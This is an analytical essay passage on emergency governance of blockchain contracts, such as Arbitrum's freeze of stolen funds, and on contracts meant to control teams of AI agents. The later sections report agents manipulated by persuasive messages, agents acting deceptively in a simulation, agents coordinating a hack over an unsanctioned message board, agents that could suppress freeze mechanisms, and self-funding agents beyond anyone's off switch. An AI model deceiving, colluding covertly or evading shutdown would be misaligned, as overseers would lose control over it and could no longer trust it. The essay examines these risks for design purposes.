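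Defenders of the freeze have good answers to some of these objections. Token holders choose the Council's members and can replace them. The freeze is on the public record, and everyone already knew the Council could act this way. A vote of all token holders would have taken weeks, and since anyone can read proposals, the thief would have known to move the money on the first day. Greenfield himself noted that Aave's slower voting process could not adjust its risk settings in time during the same crisis.

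By the threshold formula, an attacker needs nine keys to misuse the Council's power but only four to block it. Nine keys are hard to obtain, but they would give an attacker power over everything on the network, including the seven agents' contract if firms X and Y deployed it on Arbitrum. The contract recognises an agent only by its address, so nine Council members, or a thief with nine of their keys, could in principle cast five approvals in the agents' names, and the immutable voting rule would count them as valid.

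### Releasing what the Council froze

The Council can freeze money in one transaction, but it left the release to token holders, which is much slower. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance was hacked in October 2026, and Coin Insider's *Arbitrum DAO Vote Could Return 8,426 ETH and 74.56 Million ARB* reports that the Council then used a similar method to move 8,426 ETH and 74.56 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, to a holding address at 00:08 UTC on 30 October.

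On 5 November, Binance asked the Arbitrum DAO to release the frozen funds. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives a timetable of one week for discussion, one week for a non-binding vote, two weeks for the binding vote, and about 18 days for waiting and cross-chain confirmation. These add up to about 46 days, though Binance estimates 49. Releasing the funds requires another temporary upgrade of the Inbox.

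A change of this kind needs votes from half of the tokens available for voting, with a minimum of 150 million ARB. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB before the 4 December deadline. The frozen ARB alone would have covered about half of the 150 million minimum. If the Council had left it with the thief, the thief could have become one of the largest voters in the organisation deciding what to do about the theft.

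Binance offered to pay, without limit, for any legal claims or penalties that arise from the freeze or the release. The promise covers the Council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, the company that develops the network. They have reason to want it, because people with a claim of their own went to court after the April freeze.

### What courts can reach

DeFi companies and DAOs had set up a relief fund, DeFi United, for those hurt by the KelpDAO theft. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* says the fund had secured over $300 million by 30 April, more than the thieves took. Arbitrum's token holders were asked to add the frozen ether to it. ForkLog reports that at almost the same time, a New York court ordered Arbitrum DAO not to move the ether. The plaintiffs are victims of North Korean terrorism who had won more than $300 million in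 compensation from the North Korean government, and they argue that the ether is North Korean property.

The plaintiffs classified the DAO as a general partnership, whose members can be personally liable for its debts. Voting continued regardless, with more than 99 per cent in favour. The vote was non-binding. *Arbitrum delegates back $71 Million ETH recovery plan despite U.S. seizure fight* (cryptonewz, 2026) reports that the rules delayed any transfer by at least eight days. An on-chain vote does not check for court orders, so the delegates would have to decide for themselves whether to obey one.

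Under the proposal for Binance's money, nobody may submit the proposal for a binding vote or deliver the assets while a court order forbids the transfer. On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi issued an injunction that names the Arbitrum Foundation among the parties holding assets from the hack. By freezing stolen money, the Council had given anyone with a claim to that money a reason to take Arbitrum to court.

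A contract that nobody controls offers no such target, as a US appeals court found in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in November 2024. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding payments, in 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued. The law allowed the Treasury to block the "property" of foreign persons, so the judges had to decide whether the service's immutable contracts were property.

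The court ruled that the contracts were not property, because property is something a person can own, and an owner can keep other people out. In 2020, more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's power to change these contracts, and nobody could stop others from using them. The sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from using them either. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

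The ruling interprets one statute and leaves open how to treat contracts that someone can still change, so it does not put immutable code beyond all regulation. It also did not shield developers from prosecution. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Firm X would likewise still own its share of a budget, since a court could order X to instruct its agents to pay.

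### Who acts, and for whom

The table sets the main cases side by side, with the time from the loss to the first effective response.

| Case | Who intervened | How soon | Authority | Who went without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Ethereum's operators | 33 days | Their choice of software, after an informal vote | Victims of other thefts |
| Parity, 2017 | Nobody | Never | A coin vote rejected the rescue | Owners of all 587 wallets |
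| Balancer, 2025 | Balancer's team, for newer pools | The same morning | A pause function with a time limit | Most depositors in older pools |
| MANTRA, 2026 | The chain's validators | After nearly four hours undetected | Their control of block production | Owners of 94.7% of the stolen tokens |
| Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | Validators | About a day, including the transfer | Agreement among themselves | Owners of the $1.8 million that left |
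| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Nine Council members | About two days | Emergency powers given by token holders | Those whose losses lay on other chains, about three-quarters of the total |

In the successful rescues, the thief usually had to leave the money in place for a while or chose to. The DAO's attacker could not move it for weeks, and KelpDAO's attacker left $71 million at one address for two days. MANTRA's attacker, by contrast, moved almost everything in the first hours. An AI agent that can exploit a contract can probably also move the proceeds quickly, so slow interventions may work less often in future. These cases all reached the news, so small thefts in which nobody could help are probably missing.

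Most of these cases involved a trade-off between speed and broad consent. Ethereum's operators had a month to debate and still split the chain, while the Council needed two days and the consent of at most twelve people. Balancer did better on both speed and consent, because users could read the terms of the pause before depositing and the team needed nobody's agreement to use it. But someone had to plan the pause before deployment, and the period in which it could be used had to last until the attack.

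A theft of firms X and Y's $50,000 budget would probably not prompt any of the larger rescues. Nobody would fork Ethereum over that amount, a council that spent hours debating whether to freeze $71 million would have little reason to meet, and validators would be unlikely to stop a chain for a day. The same people could still change the chain the contract runs on for reasons unrelated to the two firms. X and Y therefore have to read the chain's emergency rules as well as their own contract, and if they want someone able to stop a theft from the contract, they have to appoint that person themselves.

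## How far the lessons apply to language-model agents

The contracts in these cases held money for people, whereas those proposed for agents would determine what software may do. Nobody appears to have published a detailed account of a deployed contract that failed while AI agents were voting through it, so claims about how such contracts would fail are inferences from other contracts, the designers' papers and tests of agents in other settings.

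The nearest case is a theft that involved privileged access. White reports in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* that one attacker robbed three members of the "Artificial Superintelligence Alliance", which aims to build decentralised general AI, within a day. The attacker took assets from sixteen wallets, created tokens without authorisation and withdrew almost $290,000 from a payroll contract. The spread of the thefts suggested that the attacker had significant access to all three companies' systems. White doesn't mention a faulty voting rule, so the case supports the worry about stolen keys but is not evidence about voting.

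Researchers have tested agents as voters mainly on old decisions. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an experiment in which Capponi and colleagues had agents vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs. The agents' votes agreed strongly with the human results. This suggests that a language model can imitate a typical voter on a typical proposal, but it does not show that the model would resist a proposal written to deceive it. In a vote like BonkDAO's, agreeing with the recorded result would mean approving the theft. Ruan and Zhang have so far run only pilots, with five agents and mock contracts written in Python.

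### Where the comparison holds

A payment that five agents approve is as final as the one that drained BonkDAO. Marino and Juels contrast this finality with banks, which can often reverse a transfer to the wrong recipient. Agents also leave less time to object. BonkDAO's members had six days to read the hostile proposal, but the seven-agent rule pays out on the fifth approval, and the agents could propose, approve and pay within a minute.

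Attackers may also be able to manipulate agents with just a persuasive message. Ruan cites a 2025 benchmark, the Agent Security Bench, in which combined attacks succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time on average across ten scenarios. Agents may also turn hostile themselves. In a simulated economy called La Serenissima, 31.4 per cent of agents behaved deceptively during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. If each of the seven agents independently had a 31.4 per cent chance of becoming deceptive, the chance of at least three doing so, enough to block a vote, would be 38 per cent. The chance of at least five, enough to spend the budget, would be 3.5 per cent. Both results come from artificial tests of older models, and Ruan uses them to argue for a product, so they are better evidence that the danger exists than of its size.

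Designers' assumptions can also fail quickly. Ruan and Zhang calculate that, with their default settings, their system's treasury would take in $51,000 a month from fees and penalties and pay out $98,700. They rely on the human overseers to adjust the settings. If nobody could change them, a reserve of $500,000 would last about ten and a half months.

### Actions outside the contract

A contract binds only the actions that have to pass through it. In DeFi, the assets are usually tokens on a blockchain, so a thief has to send a transaction to take them. Agents do most of their work off the blockchain, where they can email a customer or copy a database without involving the contract. The seven-agent contract controls the $50,000 in its own balance, but an agent with the release server's password could bypass it.

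Ruan and Zhang promise that no task can skip their checks, assuming that every economically significant step goes through the chain. Kaul and colleagues likewise assume that their service evaluates every consequential action before the agent carries it out. The blockchain enforces this for payments from a contract's balance, but firms must enforce it for everything else by taking away any password or key that lets an agent act without approval.

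A spending limit also does not cover money that agents obtain elsewhere. Marino and Juels point out that agents might learn to use a blockchain, for instance by writing their own tools, even if their developers never gave them a wallet.

Agents can also coordinate outside the blockchain. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI agents that had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack. If five of the seven agents agreed on their votes this way, the blockchain would still record five separate approvals. Ruan and Zhang look for such blocs by comparing how agents rank several options, but they acknowledge that agents who coordinate only on high-stakes votes may escape detection indefinitely. The seven-agent rule would provide even less evidence, because it records only approvals.

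### Who can switch the agents off

An operator who hosts an agent can shut it down, whatever the contract says. How far this power extends depends on who owns the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If X owned all seven agents, its staff could end most emergencies by shutting them all down, but if X owns four and Y owns three, each firm can stop only its own.

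Under the five-vote rule, though, that is enough to block a payment, because nobody can collect five approvals without both X's four agents and Y's three. Each firm therefore already has an informal pause, which DeFi platforms lack because they cannot turn off their users. But H can still approve a proposal that is at least 24 hours old, and a thief who has copied the agents' keys can keep voting after the programs stop. Shutting down the agents also doesn't get the money out, since that still takes five votes or H.

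No operator can switch off an agent that holds its own keys and runs on hardware outside anyone's control. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, people would deploy such agents to earn money. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* adds that services such as Venice.ai already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so an agent can pay to keep itself running. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call agents that sustain themselves without human involvement "a near-term possibility". This is a forecast, but it affects the choice of rules. A stop function in the contract is a backup to the off switch for hosted agents, but it may be the only way to cut off self-sustaining agents' access to the shared budget. Even then, an agent with its own income could keep running.

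### Rules that need judgment

A contract can check that a payment is below $5,000, but not that it is sensible. For example, Ruan and Zhang's automatic review of new task contracts tests whether the budget is within bounds, whether agents with the required skills exist, whether the branches of government stay separate and whether the tasks' dependencies are consistent. These are all questions about numbers and structure, and there is no equivalent test for a rule such as "do not release software that would mislead customers".

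Kaul and colleagues define an attack as successful if the permission check accepts an action that the owner did not intend. They give the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a set amount. A refund below the limit passes the check even if the customer never agreed to it or a manager should have reviewed it first.

Someone can translate such a rule into conditions a program can check, or ask another language model to judge each case and report a verdict to the contract. The contract then relies on that model as it would on any oracle. Ruan and Zhang's guardian module, which freezes agents that stray, takes its measurements outside the chain. They acknowledge that a malicious program could suppress one of the freeze mechanisms, because the mechanism runs on the same infrastructure as the program. An immutable rule that freezes an agent when its score is too high is only as reliable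 as the software that calculates the score.

Formal verification would help agents' contracts less than it could have helped The DAO, because nobody can write a formula for a good software release. For the same reason, people will probably disagree more often about whether an agents' contract has failed.

### No community to fork a private system

The DAO's investors recovered their ether because thousands of other people had a reason to care about Ethereum. A private agent system has no such community. If firms X and Y run their contract on their own small blockchain, they can edit the ledger whenever both agree, and if X runs all the computers, X can edit it alone. The contract's immutability is then no stronger than an agreement between the firms, or X's own restraint, and is weaker than it would be on a public chain.

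The firms in a private system can abandon a faulty contract and start another, because copying seven agents and ten lines of code costs almost nothing. They would lose only the money trapped in the old contract, and could keep that loss small by adding money a week at a time. Token holders can't restart so easily, because their token has value only while other people keep using it.

### Three designs and five faults

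The seven-agent example shows how much the choice of design matters. In each version below, the contract holds $50,000 and can pay out at most $5,000 a day. The original rule had no daily limit. Five votes approve an action, and if the agents have not decided within 24 hours, H decides.

- In the immutable design, nobody can change anything, including the list of voters and H's address.
- In the operator design, firm X holds a single key that can replace all the code at once.
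- The mixed design is the one already described for X and Y. The daily limit is permanent, four of five council members can replace the voters and the voting rule after seven days unless either firm cancels, and two of three guardians can stop payments for ten days.

Each design then meets the same five faults:

- The tally has an error that counts an agent again each time it approves, so a thief with one agent's key can pass anything.
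- Three agents are lost for good.
- Five agents are near-copies, and one deceptive message persuades them all to make a payment.
- A thief steals the administrator's key, or four council keys in the mixed design.
- The agents properly approve a release that turns out to send customers' data to an outsider.

The table assumes that a thief takes a full day's allowance at once, that someone notices before the next day's allowance becomes available, and that H still answers. The results are deduced from the rules, not drawn from real failures.

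| Fault | Design | Who can act | How soon | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally error | Immutable | Honest agents, by moving the money out | From the next day, in daily instalments | $5,000 to $50,000 |
| Tally error | Operator | X | Hours | $5,000 |
| Tally error | Mixed | Guardians, then the council | About half an hour to stop, seven days or more to repair | $5,000 and at least a week of payments delayed |
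| Three lost voters | Immutable | H only | 24 hours for each decision | No money, but the agents lose their vote permanently |
| Three lost voters | Operator | X | Hours | No money, but Y depends on X to replace its agents fairly |
| Three lost voters | Mixed | H, then the council | 24 hours for each decision, seven days or more to replace voters | About a week of slower decisions |
| Five duplicate voters | All three | Whoever runs any one of the five | Hours | $5,000 |
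| Stolen administrator key | Immutable | No such key exists | Not applicable | Nothing |
| Stolen administrator key | Operator | Nobody in time | The theft takes one transaction | $50,000 |
| Stolen administrator key | Mixed | Either firm, by cancelling | Within seven days | Nothing, if either firm notices |
| Approved but harmful release | All three | Staff who control the release server | Minutes after someone notices | Whatever data has already gone |

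With the tally error, the immutable contract's daily limit slows both the theft and any rescue. The honest agents can move the money to a better contract, but only $5,000 a day, and they would have to race the thief for each day's allowance. One honest agent could use the error to approve a rescue transfer alone, much as volunteers used the attacker's own method to move The DAO's remaining ether. If the thief took half of the allowances for the remaining nine days, the total loss would be $27,500.

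In the mixed design, the stop lasts ten days and a repair takes seven days to come into force, so the council has three days to write, test and sign the new code. If the council takes longer, payments resume before the repair is in force.

After three voters are lost, which has a 28.8 per cent chance of happening within three years on the earlier illustrative figures, the immutable design works only as long as H does. The mixed design depends on cooperation between X and Y, because either can cancel the other's choice of replacements. If they are in a dispute, the group stays as stuck as it would be under the immutable design.

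The best repair for the duplicate voters is outside the contract. The owner of any one of the five can put a different model behind its key, and then only four will share a weakness. The guardians in the mixed design could also stop payments during the switch. But if designers tried to prevent tampering by making an immutable contract accept only approved programs, they would rule out this repair, which is the simplest remedy for bad judgment.

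None of the three designs would prevent the harmful release. The daily limit doesn't help, because no money moves. The seven-day notice applies to changes in the rules, not to ordinary actions, and the guardians' stop blocks payments but not releases. Only a check before the action, such as the one Kaul and colleagues propose, could prevent the harm. But someone has to mark which releases need a review, and if the agent proposing the release does this, it can mark a dangerous one as routine.

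The table also allows a rough comparison between the immutable and operator designs. Let *e* be the chance in a year that someone exploits a tally error, and *t* the chance that someone steals the operator's key. In the half-and-half race, a tally error costs $22,500 more under the immutable design than under the operator design, while a stolen key costs $50,000 more under the operator design. The operator design is therefore cheaper only if

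22,500*e* > 50,000*t*

so *e* must be more than about 2.2 times *t*. This leaves out lost voters, who count against the immutable design, and the possibility that X rewrites the rule in its own favour, which counts against the operator design.

The mixed design loses little in any of these cases, but it is expensive to run. Five council members, three guardians, H and the two firms' cancelling keys add up to eleven keys besides the agents' own. If testing each key and checking for alerts took an hour a month, at $50 an hour, the cost would be $6,600 a year, or 13 per cent of the budget the design protects. The firms could give several keys to one person, but a thief would then need to steal from fewer people.

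### Hard limits

Spending caps and minimum delays are the easiest rules to justify making immutable. The contract enforces them by comparing two numbers, so they need no judgment. They also still work after an attacker has won a governance vote, as a fixed minimum delay would have at Term Finance.

The main argument against fixing a cap is that the right amount changes. A limit of $5,000 a day may be too small in three years if the product grows, and it would block an urgent payment of $8,000. Designers can reduce this problem by fixing a proportion instead. With a balance of $50,000, a cap of 10 per cent of the balance per day would start at the same $5,000 but rise whenever the firms added money. A thief who took the maximum for ten days would leave about $17,400, while under the fixed amount nothing would be left. But the firms would need about three weeks to move nine-tenths of the money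 to a new contract.

Another option is a permanent ceiling on daily payments, with an adjustable limit below it. The council could lower the limit immediately, but nobody could raise it above the ceiling. However, anyone who controlled the council could lower the limit to zero and block all payments.

### Voting thresholds

A fixed threshold of five votes protects Y from X's four agents. It also stops an attacker who wins one ballot from lowering the threshold for the next.

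The right voting threshold depends on facts that change after deployment, such as how many agents still work and how often they make the same mistakes. Ruan and Zhang require 60 per cent of agents to take part in a vote. In a group of seven, at least five must vote, so losing three would make a valid vote impossible. Human overseers set this minimum, and agents cannot change it.

X and Y could instead allow only changes that both firms sign. If one firm disappeared, though, the threshold would become permanent anyway.

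### Membership

A fixed list of voters keeps outsiders from buying voting rights the way the attackers of BonkDAO and Term did. It also prevents one firm from gaining a majority by adding agents.

However, the contract lists only the agents' keys and does not fix how the agents judge, and a group with a permanent list cannot replace the voters it loses. The firms could instead fix only the number of seats each firm has and let each choose its own agents, but then a thief who stole X's key for choosing agents would control four votes.

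### Escalation contacts

Whoever can change H's address can gain H's power, which is a good reason to make the contact hard to change.

However, a permanent address that nobody answers is worse than none, because the firms may rely on it. They could instead allow the address to be changed after a delay, during which H, the current contact, could cancel the change. This would let H block an unwanted replacement if H is paying attention. But a thief with H's key could also cancel every attempt to remove H's address, so the firms would need a way to overrule H by acting together.

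Ruan and Zhang's design for human overseers forbids anyone from being the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type. A similar rule could help if H were a group of three people. Each would have to act regularly, so the group would discover a missing person or lost key after a few decisions instead of in an emergency. The group would still need enough time to read what the agents send. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines, and seven programs can easily produce more proposals than three people can judge.

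### The power to stop

If the agents could vote to remove the stop function, it would fail when people most needed it. Making the function permanent also avoids the problem with Balancer's older pools, which could no longer be paused when they were attacked because their pause period had expired. It is just as important to make the limits on the function permanent, because a guardian who can only block payments is much less dangerous than one who can also redirect them.

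If the power to stop payments is permanent, a thief with two guardian keys could keep interrupting them for as long as the contract exists. The guardians will also leave their jobs eventually, so if the list of guardians is permanent too, the power will lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The firms could make only the effect and length of a stop permanent, and let the council replace the guardians after the usual notice. But a thief with four council keys could then replace the guardians with accomplices unless one of the firms cancelled the change.

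A stop has to last longer than the notice period for repairs, so designers who fix the length of one also have to fix the length of the other, or at least permanently cap the notice period.
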